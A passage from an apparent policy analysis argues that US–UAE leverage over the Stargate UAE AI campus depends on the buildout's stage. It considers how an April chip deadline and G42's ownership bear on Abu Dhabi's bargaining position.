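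Both arguments can be right, because they describe different stages of the buildout. If the campus reaches several gigawatts and American companies rely on it, cutting off supplies will harm US interests, and Abu Dhabi will have real influence. By December 2026 the UAE had pledged its money and removed its Chinese equipment, but no one had independently confirmed any capacity at Stargate UAE that Americans stood to lose. The April deadline therefore falls at a bad time for Abu Dhabi. A long extension would be worth more to it than the extra chips alone, because it could negotiate over G42's ownership again once it had a working campus.
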